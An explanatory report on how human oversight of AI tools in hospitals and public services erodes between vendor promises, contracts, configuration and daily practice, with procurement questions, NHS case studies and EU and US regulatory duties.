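# Why AI oversight in use differs from what buyers were promised, and how procurement can keep it real

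## What a promise of human oversight contains

Human oversight of an AI system means a person monitors the system's output, judges it, and can step in when it is wrong. Hospitals, benefit offices and police forces that buy AI rely heavily on this safeguard. The software drafts a note or recommends a decision, and an employee reviews it before anyone acts on it. A system has a "human in the loop" when a person must review its output before it takes effect. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws its lessons from policing, describes human review as the most common safety measure offered for high-stakes AI.

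*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), adopts four conditions for effective oversight. The system must give the reviewer a way to intervene and override it. The reviewer must have enough information to judge the output and enough authority to reject it. The reviewer's intentions must also fit the job, so someone whose manager rewards keeping the queue short may fail this condition while meeting the other three. An override button meets only the first condition. A full oversight design therefore states who reviews which outputs, when, and with what information, time and authority.

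### How a purchase runs

An organisation that wants to buy a system first specifies what it needs. It then issues a tender, and vendors reply with prices and with claims about accuracy, safety and supervision. The buyer and the winning vendor sign a contract. During installation, technical staff connect the software to the buyer's records and choose its settings. Go-live is the day real work starts to depend on the software. At renewal, some years later, the buyer extends the contract, renegotiates it or leaves.

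Sales staff, procurement officers and lawyers dominate the early stages, while IT staff and department managers dominate the later ones. The reviewers who will check the system's outputs in daily work may first see it in a training session. Adesuyi, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps*, recommend a wider group for the go-live decision at an English hospital: a clinical lead for the department, the clinical safety officer, and people from informatics, nursing, information governance, IT and audit.

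The team looked back at two AI projects at its own hospital, one for detecting fractures and one for prostate scans, and scored how much of the necessary preparation was done by go-live or the start of the pilot. Information governance scored 100% in both projects and procurement 80%. Workforce readiness, which includes training and preparation for over-reliance on the AI, scored 60% for the fracture tool and 40% for the prostate tool. Monitoring and stop rules (conditions for switching a system off) scored 40% and 20%. The team graded its own projects using a checklist derived from them, so the percentages reflect organised recollection more than measurement. Still, both projects were much better prepared on purchasing paperwork than on the training and monitoring that a human reviewer depends on.

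### Four versions of one oversight design

By the time a system is in use, its oversight design exists in four versions. The invented examples below show how much these versions can differ without anyone lying.

| Version | Where it exists | Example |
|---|---|---|
| As sold | Tender reply, brochure, demonstration | A clinician reviews every output. |
| As contracted | Contract and its schedules | The customer is responsible for appropriate clinical review. |
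| As configured | Software settings, permissions, staff rota | Outputs enter a shared queue; one click accepts; the patient's record opens in a separate window. |
| As practised | What reviewers do on a shift | Reviewers read the long outputs with care and accept most short ones at a glance. |

A commitment to human oversight can be lost before a contract is signed. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) traces an imagined targeting system through the US defence department's procedure for acquiring software. The department has extensive guidance on responsible AI and human oversight, but the procedure requires neither an oversight plan nor a dedicated review gate. Whether the guidance is applied to a given programme therefore depends on what local staff add. Because the scenario is hypothetical, the paper shows how oversight could be left out but doesn't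 document a purchase in which it was.

Poland's job centres show how human oversight can exist in the rules but be difficult to exercise in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, an algorithm there sorted job seekers into three categories, which determined how much help they received. Advisers had the formal authority to override it, but according to the EDPS, they had heavy workloads, too little training, no clear guidance on when to override, and a display that made the result hard to assess. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. An auditor who read only the rules would have missed these obstacles.

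Political scientists have called this kind of disconnect an "implementation gap" since the 1970s. *Local implementation of public health policies revealed by the COVID-19 crisis* cites Pressman and Wildavsky's use of the term for the distance between a policy's goals and its execution, and their finding that a longer chain of implementation carries a higher risk of breakdown. An oversight design goes through three hand-overs between the sales claim and daily practice. Even if each one preserves a given requirement nine times in ten, the requirement arrives intact only about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

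### Fidelity, adaptation and work as done

Implementation science studies how new practices get into routine use, and how they change or fail on the way. One of its central ideas is fidelity, the degree to which people carry out a practice as its designers intended. *From concept to content* applies a framework by Carroll and colleagues to care for frail older people. The framework divides adherence into content (the active ingredients), coverage (how much of them reached the target group), frequency (how often) and duration (for how long).

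For AI review, the content is comparing an output with the evidence behind it, and coverage is the share of outputs compared this way. A reviewer can open all of the day's outputs without comparing any of them with the evidence, so coverage looks complete in the log even though the content is missing. *Systematic evaluation of implementation fidelity of complex interventions* adds that people are more likely to carry out a practice faithfully when its description is detailed, and "clinician review" gives almost no detail.

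Perfect fidelity to the original design is nonetheless the wrong goal. *Beyond Adoption* (Greenhalgh, Wherton and colleagues, 2017) draws on earlier research to argue that a supplier's product is always incomplete until its users have fitted it to their own setting, and warns against overzealous measures of fidelity. Reviewers who decide to read the riskiest outputs first have adapted the design and perhaps improved it, whereas accepting a whole batch at the end of a shift defeats its purpose. Telling these apart requires knowing what the review was for, which is another reason to record its purpose early.

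Safety researchers similarly distinguish *work as imagined*, which is how managers and policymakers picture a job, from *work as done*, which is how people do it under real constraints. Erik Hollnagel introduced the pair. Shorrock and Williams later added *work as prescribed*, the written rules, and *work as disclosed*, what people tell others about their work. *Exploring how patient involvement is enacted in the Swedish national system* (Petersson, Määttä and colleagues, 2026) used all four to study patient representatives in Swedish health planning. The oversight design as sold corresponds roughly to work as imagined, the contracted version to work as prescribed, and the practised version to work as done.

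The configured version has no clear counterpart, but it deserves separate treatment because software settings can determine things that no rule mentions, such as whether accepting an output takes less effort than rejecting it. Work as disclosed matters to a buyer because a manager who asks reviewers whether they check everything learns what they are willing to report. Petersson's team note that this depends on trust and on whether people expect fair treatment. Work as done is harder to study. The Swedish researchers had five documents, nine interviews and two observed meetings, and the meetings provided only limited examples of it.

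Some gap will remain whatever the buyer does. *Implementing resilience engineering for healthcare quality improvement using the CARE model* rejects the assumption that organisations can close it completely, because staff will always have to adjust procedures to local conditions. A sensible buyer looks for departures from procedure that disable the safeguard and tolerates many others.

Two frameworks help explain where departures come from. NASSS, a framework for new health technologies, stands for nonadoption, abandonment, scale-up, spread and sustainability. Greenhalgh and colleagues built it from a literature review and six British programmes, including video consultations and GPS tracking for people with cognitive impairment. Its seven domains are the patient's condition, the technology, the value it offers, the people who must adopt it, the organisation, the wider context, and how all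 of these change together over time. Users rate each domain as simple, complicated or complex. Programmes with complexity in several domains "rarely, if ever, became mainstreamed". NASSS is meant to help people judge in advance whether a programme is likely to last, or explain afterwards why it did not.

The Consolidated Framework for Implementation Research (CFIR) is a longer list of factors that help or hinder implementation at a site. Reardon, Damschroder and colleagues (2025), in *The Consolidated Framework for Implementation Research (CFIR) User Guide*, count 48 factors, some with subdivisions, under five headings: the innovation, the outer setting, the inner setting, the individuals involved and the implementation process. They caution that CFIR was not designed to specify how to carry out an implementation. Adesuyi and colleagues wrote their checklist because neither framework can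 be used to decide whether a particular system should go live on a given date.

### Who checks whom

Much of what researchers know about how people work with advisory software in medicine predates the current wave of AI. Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives clinicians patient-specific warnings or advice. It often works through alerts in the electronic health record (EHR), the software a hospital or practice uses to keep patient records and enter orders. Peek, Capurro and colleagues explain in *Bridging the Gap* (2024) that most CDS has historically followed rules written by human experts, whereas AI-based CDS derives its model from data.

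Suppose a doctor prescribes penicillin to a patient with a recorded allergy, and the software shows an alert. The doctor can change the order or override the alert. An override is any decision to reject or dismiss the software's advice. It may be right or wrong, and clinicians override a great many drug alerts, often with good reason. Too many alerts, or too many irrelevant ones, cause alert fatigue, in which people pay less attention to all of them.

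In this classic arrangement the software checks the clinician, but when an AI system drafts a note or a reply to a patient, the clinician checks the software. A doctor who ignores a correct allergy alert leaves the patient with the order the doctor would have written anyway, whereas a reviewer who misses an invented symptom in an AI draft lets in an error that would not have existed without the system. The typical human failing also changes from alert fatigue to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking even when it is wrong. Experiments have found this bias in experienced radiologists as well as novices. Who checks whom depends on the task, not on whether the software uses AI. An AI model that warns of sepsis still produces alerts, which prompt the clinician to take a second look at the patient, though the clinician also has to judge the alert.

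Ambient scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note, show how hard it can be to check software's output. Preston, Habli and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation* that the draft may arrive only after the patient has left, so the clinician has to check it from memory, perhaps after several similar appointments. An omission can be harder to spot than an invented diagnosis because nothing on the page points to it. The article argues from human-factors research and does not measure how many errors clinicians miss, but it gives good reason to doubt that being legally responsible for a note gives a clinician effective control over it.

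*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* takes this doubt further. With a narrow tool, the human decides whether a result makes sense given context the tool lacks. A general-purpose system does the analysis itself, and checking it properly takes the time and expertise that the purchase was supposed to free. On this view, a buyer cannot have both the full saving and the full safeguard. That seems right for a summary of a long case file, where the only thorough check is to read the file. It is less convincing where checking an output takes far less work than producing it, as when a reviewer compares one extracted dose with the prescription.

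The change of direction also affects how override and correction rates should be interpreted. Frequent overrides of a drug alert may point to a badly tuned alert. Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026) observe in *Generating Real-World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* that rare corrections of AI drafts may reflect either accurate drafts or reviewers who have stopped reading. The human is also not always the better judge. The same paper cites a study of AI that extracted hospital quality measures from records, in which human error accounted for nearly half of the disagreements between the AI and the staff.

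### Each output, exceptions or totals

Vendors use "human oversight" to describe very different arrangements. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) distinguishes three. A person in the loop approves each decision, which gives the tightest control but tends to become rubber-stamping as volume rises. A person on the loop monitors the system and intervenes in exceptional cases, which requires vigilance that fades over time. A person over the loop sets objectives and reviews aggregate results, such as monthly error rates, so they may learn of harm to an individual too late to prevent it. An organisation can combine the three, keeping individual approval for the highest-stakes decisions.

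Sources define these labels differently. Poursoltan and colleagues use "on the loop" to mean that the AI acts first and staff review afterwards. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications of language models, uses the same phrase for supervising aggregate behaviour, which Darapaneni and colleagues would call "over the loop". A buyer who reads "human-on-the-loop" in a tender therefore has to ask whether an output takes effect before anyone sees it, and whether the reviewer sees every output, a selection or only the totals.

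### A hypothetical hospital

Suppose a hospital buys an AI tool that produces 600 outputs a day. Thirty of them (5 per cent) are wrong, and nothing on the screen marks which. The vendor promises that a clinician will review each output, and the hospital assigns two reviewers, who each work seven hours a day. The promise does not specify what a reviewer must compare an output with, whether the output must wait for that check, or who takes over the queue when one of the reviewers is ill.

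## Turning the vendor's description of oversight into claims that can be tested

Vendors of medical AI often promise that "the clinician stays in control". This is almost impossible to disprove, because even a clinician who accepts every output unread could have rejected any of them, and so is still in control in some sense. To hold a vendor to the promise, a buyer needs claims that could turn out to be false, and needs to decide beforehand what evidence would disprove them.

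A buyer can turn most of a vendor's description into testable claims by asking six questions, one for each part of an oversight design. The buyer also has to account for any legal definition of oversight that applies to the system. At the hypothetical hospital, the vendor promised that a clinician would review each of the 600 daily outputs. The table uses the six questions to turn that promise into claims the hospital can check.

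| Question | Testable claim | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Who reviews? | One of two named, trained clinicians reviews each output, and a named deputy covers absences. | Compare the software's user log with the rota and the training list, including a day when a reviewer was ill. |
| Which outputs? | The reviewers open all 600, including those the software produces overnight. | Count the outputs produced and the outputs opened on the same day. |
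| Before what? | No output enters a patient's record until a reviewer accepts it. | Leave some test outputs unreviewed for a day and see where they turn up. |
| With what evidence? | The part of the record that supports the output appears beside it. | Give reviewers past cases and count how many they can judge without opening another window. |
| In how much time? | A reviewer can compare an output with that evidence in the time the rota allows. | Time reviewers on a sample that includes long and difficult cases. |
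| With what power to refuse? | Rejecting takes no more steps than accepting and needs no manager's approval, and someone then does the work by hand. | Reject ten test outputs and follow what happens to each. |

Suppose the hospital leaves some test outputs unreviewed and discovers that anything still waiting at midnight goes into the record automatically. The vendor may have chosen this setting to keep the queue from delaying the wards. But on a day when the reviewers reach only 500 outputs, the other 100 enter the record unread. If errors fall evenly across the queue, those 100 include about five of the day's 30 wrong outputs, which the reviewers would miss however careful they were. The vendor could accurately have claimed only that a clinician *can* review each output.

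The table also shows that the vendor can't keep the whole promise by itself. The vendor controls where an unreviewed output goes, what appears beside it and how many clicks a rejection takes. The hospital controls the staff, the rota, the training and whether reviewers get into trouble for rejecting a lot of outputs. A useful tender reply separates what the vendor controls from what the hospital controls. A vendor can guarantee that "the software holds every output until a user with the reviewer role accepts it". It can also report how many seconds a review took at other hospitals, and a vendor with no figure may never have measured it. The table omits the EDPS's condition that reviewers' intentions must fit the job, because nothing in a tender reply could show whether it is met.

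*Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage* describes a public clinic in Singapore that takes 300 to 450 chest X-rays a month and introduced an AI tool in January 2025. The tool sorts each X-ray as normal or abnormal and shows a heat map and tabulated findings in the usual viewer. The patient's own doctor may act on a "normal" X-ray straight away, and a radiologist's report follows by the next day. An "abnormal" X-ray goes to a radiologist the same day. A doctor who is unsure about a "normal" result can ask for an early radiologist's review, and a doctor who is confident about an "abnormal" one can act without waiting. A good answer can be as short as this description, which covers everything in the table except time. A buyer can also see from it that the design is weakest when the AI and the doctor both miss something, because the patient may have gone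 home before the radiologist looks at the X-ray.

### What "a second set of eyes" promises

Sales language rarely comes in this form. *Transformational AI diagnostic tool made available to radiologists*, on the website of the vendor Harrison.ai, describes a chest X-ray tool as "a second set of eyes for clinicians" and says it also sorts cases by urgency. To sort them, the software has to process each X-ray before any clinician looks at it. The tool therefore affects how long patients wait as well as how they are diagnosed, and a buyer has to ask the six questions separately for each use. Even if a clinician eventually reads every X-ray, a patient may be seen late because the software ranked a cancer as routine.

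A later page from the same company, *From Pilot to National Infrastructure*, describes a second set of eyes that "does not tire" and "does not miss the subtle". Software doesn't tire, but that isn't evidence that it is accurate. A buyer can test the claim about subtle findings by running the tool on old X-rays from patients who turned out to have cancer and counting how many cancers it misses.

There is reason to expect a mixed result. EMJ's *Lung Cancer AI Detection Accuracy Varied Across Models* covers a 2026 comparison of commercial lung cancer tools, which often flagged different patients. Some found more tumours than radiologists did, but often raised many more false alarms. Tools that disagree this much can't all be catching the subtle cases. Two tenders that both offer "a second reader" may therefore be offering quite different things, including different amounts of work for the people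 who handle false alarms.

### Accuracy figures need the same treatment

A numerical claim looks easier to test than a slogan. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells generative AI that summarises hospital patients' records. According to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, the company advertised that its product drafts notes for doctors and nurses "so they don't have to", with a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per 100,000. A hallucination here is an incorrect or misleading output.

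In September 2024 the state of Texas settled an investigation into these claims. The Texas Attorney General's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation* (2024) alleges that the company made false and misleading statements about accuracy and safety, and says that at least four major hospitals had been giving it patient data in real time. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* quotes the state's view that the metrics were "likely inaccurate" and lists a second advertised figure, a "critical" hallucination rate below 0.001%. This is the same as the 1 per 100,000 given for "severe" hallucinations, so a hospital would have had to ask how the two terms differed.

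Pieces paid nothing in the settlement. Kelley Drye explains that the company agreed either to disclose clearly what its metrics mean or to have an outside auditor substantiate them. Becker's Hospital Review's *Company resolves AI ad dispute with Texas AG* also reports that Pieces must make sure hospital staff understand how far to rely on its product. The company denied any wrongdoing and told HIPAA Journal that it had "accurately set forth its hallucination rate" and that the state's press release misrepresented a voluntary agreement. The settlement does not establish which side was right about the rate.

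Buyers can learn from the case without taking a side. "Less than 1 per 100,000" could mean per summary, per sentence or per stated fact, and someone had to decide which errors were severe. The rate also depends on whether the vendor counted errors before or after clinicians corrected the drafts. A rate measured after correction reflects both the software and its reviewers, so a hospital that relaxed its reviews because the rate was low would be removing part of what kept it low.

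Such a figure also needs a lot of evidence. If the true rate of severe errors is *p*, the chance of finding none in *n* outputs is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to about 5% when *n* reaches 3/*p*. To support a rate below 1 in 100,000 with 95% confidence, somebody has to check about 300,000 outputs and find no severe errors. At 600 outputs a day, the hypothetical hospital would need 500 days to produce that many. It can't realistically test the claim itself, so it has to ask how many outputs the vendor checked, who checked them and against what. Even a sound figure may not hold for another hospital's patients, as buyers of Epic's sepsis model found.

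### Why selection panels miss the gap

Buyers usually read these claims in bulk and against a deadline. In 2023 NHS England launched the AI Diagnostic Fund, which gave £21 million to 12 regional imaging networks, covering 66 of England's 124 acute hospital trusts, to buy AI for chest X-rays and CT scans. Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues (2025), in *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*, followed ten of those networks between March and September 2024, and six trusts within them more closely. They carried out 51 interviews with hospital staff, network teams and suppliers, observed 57 meetings and other activities, and analysed 166 documents.

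Each network received between four and nine tenders, 6.6 on average. Sixteen suppliers competed and two won. All sixteen had already passed national checks on medical-device regulation, data protection and cybersecurity, so the panels could concentrate on how well a tool suited their own hospitals. But panel members saw little tailoring to local settings in the tenders, and suppliers' diagrams of how a tool would connect didn't match the IT systems described in the specifications.

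The panels included radiologists, radiographers and IT specialists, so they had clinical knowledge. But several members said the volume of supporting documents, some of them excessively technical, made it hard to reach an informed decision, and Ramsay and colleagues note that this made key details easier to miss. Some members also doubted their own knowledge of AI and their ability to tell the tenders apart. Under these conditions, a panel is unlikely to question a vendor's assurance that clinicians stay in control.

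Some networks dealt with the volume by asking members to score only the criteria in their own field. That is sensible for most of a tender but works badly for an oversight claim. A radiologist can judge whether the evidence on screen is sufficient, an IT manager knows where an unreviewed output will appear, and someone in finance knows whether the budget includes the reviewers' time. If each reads only their own part, it may be nobody's job to combine the answers. A panel could avoid this by requiring every supplier to answer the six questions on a single page that all members read.

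The scoring didn't help either. *Implementing artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease* (Ramsay, Herbert and colleagues, 2026), the full report on this phase of the research, gives quality 40 to 80% of the marks and price 20 to 50%, with some networks adding cultural fit, social value or sustainability. Oversight was not listed separately. It presumably counted towards quality, where a supplier could make up for a vague answer about oversight with a good accuracy study.

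Some panels chose from documents alone, while others also saw presentations. According to the report, what suppliers presented could differ from what the AI could do in local services. Demonstrations on the hospital's own imaging system came up in the interviews as a possible aid. In an afternoon, such a demonstration would show what appears beside an output and what steps a user must take to reject it. Panels may still hesitate to give demonstrations much weight, because they have to defend their scores. All the networks received queries from unsuccessful suppliers, some of whom alleged bias or brought legal challenges. A score based on a document is probably easier to justify than one based on watching a radiographer use a screen.

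All this took far longer than planned. NHS England expected contracts by November 2023 and the first clinical use in December. The three networks the researchers studied in depth signed in March, May and September 2024. The tools were in clinical use in 24 of the 66 trusts by November 2024, and in 43 by June 2025. Civil Service World's *Healing 'pilotitis'* (2026), written by the consultancy KPMG, reports that the programme covers 64 trusts and one in three chest X-rays in England. Healthcare Management's *New report calls for workforce-centred AI adoption* reports a further £20 million to reach every NHS trust by 2029.

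### The oversight design in the NHS programme

The NHS sites specified an oversight design that was more precise than most slogans. A human reader had to finish assessing the scan before opening the AI result. If the two disagreed, the human's interpretation took precedence and the reader followed local procedures for discrepancies. This order is meant to make readers harder to sway, because they have already reached a view. Experiments on reading order have tested this idea.

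The networks filled in the details differently. Seven of the ten had radiologists and radiographers reading the scans, one used radiologists only, and one opened the tool to all clinical staff, including nurse practitioners. Some ran the AI on every chest X-ray or CT scan, others only on non-urgent scans or on patients above a certain age. One site couldn't restrict the tool to trained staff because its system didn't set access person by person. It decided to keep a training log instead, but recognised that a log would be much harder to manage safely in an emergency department, where more people use the system and staff change more often.

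A buyer would also want to know whether the software hides the AI result until the reader files a report, or whether the reader has to avoid looking at it. Trainers heavily stressed the correct order, which suggests at least some sites depended on readers' discipline.

Eight of the ten networks also used the AI to prioritise scans, and one labelled them "critical", "high" or "standard". A radiologist who opens a scan from the top of a "critical" list already knows something of the AI's result, so the first read isn't fully independent. Nuffield Trust's *Evaluation of AI in chest diagnostics* (2026), an interview with three of the researchers, stresses that no clinical decisions were made without human input. That can be true of every diagnosis even if the software alone decides the order in which scans are read.

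Because of the delays, Ramsay and colleagues couldn't study the tools in daily use, so they couldn't check whether anyone kept to the design. *Implementation, Experiences, Impact, and Costs of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Diagnostics* (Ramsay, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues, 2025) is the protocol for a second phase that did study daily use, and it includes fidelity among its research questions. In the Nuffield Trust interview, the researchers report that staff generally liked the tools and that, where they could measure it, the AI had prioritised about 90% of the images that turned out to be highly suspicious for cancer. One trust had to stop using its tool because the supplier went bankrupt. The interview gives no figure for how often readers finished their own assessment first. The researchers found many trusts poorly equipped to monitor the tools' effects, so many probably couldn't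 supply one.

*Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS* (Stavropoulou, Scarbrough and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with staff at five departments before and after a chest X-ray tool went live as part of a randomised trial. Staff reading the X-rays could see the AI's output while they wrote their reports. Training had made clear that the tool only supported their decisions and that they remained responsible for the report. But radiographers tended to go along with the AI when it flagged an abnormality, even if they suspected a false alarm, because they would have to answer for a missed cancer.

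The evidence comes from interviews, so it shows what staff said about their work but not how often this happened. It does suggest splitting the question about the power to refuse into one about adding findings the AI missed and one about dismissing its flags. Adding a finding carries little risk for a reader. Dismissing a flag means accepting personal risk, so a reader who is formally free to do it may still rarely dare. Other staff may not engage with the tool at all. *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, also about chest X-rays in the NHS, mentions staff who refused to interact with it.

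Disagreement is too common for a line about "local procedures" to cover safely. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which the AI and the radiology report differed on 28,261 X-rays, or 30.3%. Experts who reviewed those cases found something that needed action in 6,750 of them. A hospital with similar figures would need a plan and staff to handle disagreements on nearly one X-ray in three.

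The same trial tested a claim that vendors make for these tools and found that prioritising X-rays requested by GPs had no significant effect on the lung cancer pathway. The second-phase NHS researchers found that suspected cancers were more likely than less urgent images to have a report within 24 hours. Both results can be true because a faster report doesn't help much if the patient then waits for a CT scan. A buyer should therefore ask a vendor who promises speed which step of the pathway the tool makes faster.

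### AI that arrives without a tender

None of this helps if an organisation adopts AI without issuing a tender. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024) draws on interviews with employees of seven American cities. All seven already used AI they had bought from outside, and five had no capacity to build their own. Employees repeatedly said that AI must go through the city's long-established purchasing processes, which were shaped by laws, guidelines and organisational habits. But AI can bypass those processes if it comes as a free trial, a purchase too small to need a tender, or a new feature in software the organisation already owns.

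Staff can also bring in AI themselves. NHS Providers cites a Royal College of Physicians survey in which 69% of 305 physicians said they had used personal AI tools to ask clinical questions, and 66% of physicians reported having no access to AI training. Vendors have made the hospital no promises about these tools, and only the doctor who asks the question reviews the answer.

A hospital can still ask the six questions, but it has to find the AI first, and the procurement office's list of contracts won't be enough. It can ask departments what their staff use, and require existing suppliers to give notice before an update adds AI outputs to a patient's record. Such an update should get the same one-page answer as a new purchase, because it gives reviewers work that perhaps nobody planned for.

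## Finding which oversight duties the law already imposes

A buyer needs to know which parts of an oversight design the law already requires, and from whom, because a vendor can't refuse a legal duty the way it can refuse to promise something in a tender. These duties vary by country, and often depend on whether the software counts as a medical device.

### What the EU AI Act requires of vendor and buyer

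The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, divides responsibility between the *provider*, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the *deployer*, which uses it at work. In most purchases, the provider is the vendor and the deployer is the buyer. The Act's human oversight duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because Annex III lists their use, such as sifting job applications or assessing claims for public benefits. Others qualify because they belong to a type of product in Annex I that needs an outside safety assessment, as many medical devices do.

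A buyer can become a provider without meaning to. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026), this can happen when an organisation puts its own brand on another company's high-risk system or creates an AI agent to sift CVs. A department that builds such an agent from software it already owns may take on a provider's duties as well as its own.

The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The provider must enable those people to understand what the system can and can't do, spot malfunctions, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, stop the system, and "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too heavily on the output. The provider can build oversight measures into the software or identify measures for the deployer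 to carry out.

Almost everything on the list, like the promise that "the clinician stays in control", concerns what a reviewer *could* do. A clear manual, a warning about automation bias and a working reject button might satisfy most of it. Article 14 goes further only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately verified it. An inspector can check this by looking for two names. However, EU or national law may exempt policing, migration, border control and asylum if it considers the rule disproportionate.

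Article 26 covers the buyer as the system's deployer. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must follow the system's instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The article's next paragraph, reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 26*, preserves the deployer's "freedom to organise its own resources and activities" when carrying out the provider's oversight measures. "Necessary support" could include enough time, but these paragraphs don't set a minimum number of reviewers or a maximum number of outputs per reviewer.

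The instructions for use can therefore create legal duties for the buyer. Suppose the hypothetical hospital's vendor writes that a clinician must compare every output with the patient's record. If the tool is high-risk, the hospital, which has two reviewers, will be legally required to make that comparison 600 times a day. Vendors have some reason to write demanding instructions, since these shift work and responsibility to the customer. The hospital should read the instructions before it signs and ask whether any existing customer manages to follow them.

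Deployers must also monitor the system and keep its logs. *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for hospitals by Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026), gives the maximum fine for breaching the high-risk duties as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Public bodies that use an Annex III system must also assess its effects on fundamental rights, and this assessment must describe the human oversight measures, according to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers*. A benefits office will therefore have to write down its oversight design, but this provision doesn't require the same of a hospital whose X-ray tool is high-risk only because it is a medical device.

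### When the European duties start

Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed both. They will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and to Annex I products, including medical devices, from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027. Guidance written before the change may give the old dates. For example, Dennstädt and colleagues gave August 2026 as the deadline in a guide published in June 2026. They also cite an EU-commissioned study in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for the Act.

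The Act won't apply to a high-risk system that was already on the market on the relevant date unless its design changes significantly. This grace period covers every copy of the same type and model, so if a vendor sold one copy in 2027, a private hospital could apparently install the same unchanged model in 2029 without taking on the duties in Article 26. A buyer should ask when the model first went on sale in the EU and which updates the vendor would treat as a significant change.

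Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The regulation sets this date in its paragraph about systems already on the market, though Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* presents it as the new deadline for all systems meant for public authorities. A public body that buys a new model in 2029 therefore shouldn't count on an extra year.

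In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving medical devices to Section B of Annex I, whose products are exempt from most of the Act, including Articles 14 and 26. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) warned that AI devices would keep the "high-risk" label but lose any meaningful high-risk obligations. Gleiss Lutz's *Healthcare and Life Sciences* reports that the Council and Parliament agreed in May 2026 not to move the devices.

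The question may return, because the trade association MedTech Europe sees a separate revision of device law as the next chance to resolve its concerns about parallel rules. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the Commission's proposal for that revision.

Machinery did move to Section B. The Commission must write the Act's design requirements, including Article 14, into machinery law, but the European Union's list of articles to carry over doesn't include Article 26. If medical devices took the same route, vendors would still have to build systems that people can oversee, while a hospital's explicit duty to provide competent people to oversee them could disappear.

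Since February 2025, providers and deployers have already had a related duty to attend to their staff's "AI literacy", meaning the knowledge needed to use AI sensibly. The Omnibus weakened this duty from ensuring a sufficient level of literacy to taking measures that support its development. A hospital that runs a training course can probably show that it complies, even if the course doesn't make anyone better at catching errors.

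### How a promise of review can decide legal status

A vendor can't avoid the AI Act's high-risk category by adding a reviewer. Data Protection Report explains that, under the Commission's draft guidelines on classification, a high-risk system stays high-risk whether or not a person reviews its output. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026, according to Duball in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*.

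American law gives human review much more weight. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. In 2016 Congress removed certain clinical decision support from the legal definition of a device, as the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. To qualify, software must meet four criteria:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals such as heart tracings.
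2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. It is intended to let that professional "independently review the basis" for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on it.

Chest X-ray tools fail the first criterion, so they are devices regardless of what the vendor promises about radiologist oversight. The fourth criterion matters most for software that works from diagnoses, test results and notes. A vendor whose product meets all four criteria can sell it without FDA review.

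Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the agency's final text of 29 January 2026, advises vendors to meet the fourth criterion by describing the intended users and patients, the data the software needs, and how they developed and tested the algorithm. With each recommendation, the software should also show relevant facts about the patient and flag missing data.

The FDA's guidance gives the example of a program that lists treatments for kidney failure, identifies the guidelines behind them and explains how the patient matches the criteria. The FDA doesn't consider this program a device. It does apply that label to a program that lists follow-up options after a mammogram but doesn't adequately disclose its inputs, gives too little detail about its training data and doesn't show which variables influenced the result. In both cases the FDA merely assumes that the clinician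 has "sufficient time and training" to assess the basis for the advice.

The two programs therefore differ in what their vendors disclose, and nobody has to measure whether clinicians read it. The second program's vendor could apparently take it out of device regulation by adding the missing information, even if clinicians never opened the page containing it. The guidance mentions usability testing only as something developers may need "in some cases". A hospital should ask any vendor that relies on this exemption how often users look at the basis for a recommendation, and for how long.

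The 2026 revision lets more software reach the market without meeting the FDA's device requirements. The FDA's 2022 guidance treated software as a device if it gave one specific answer instead of a list of options. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) says that guidance drew criticism. The FDA now says it won't enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Its examples include software that turns a radiologist's findings into a draft summary with a specific diagnostic recommendation, which a professional should review, revise and finalise. If the same software analysed the image itself, the FDA would regulate it. McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) describes the change as part of a more hands-off approach.

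According to the National Law Review, the revision also removed most of the language that made time-critical software automatically fail the third criterion, and the FDA now considers urgency mainly under the fourth. A sepsis alarm still counts as a device. The FDA reasons that people under time pressure rely more on automated advice because they can't consider other information.

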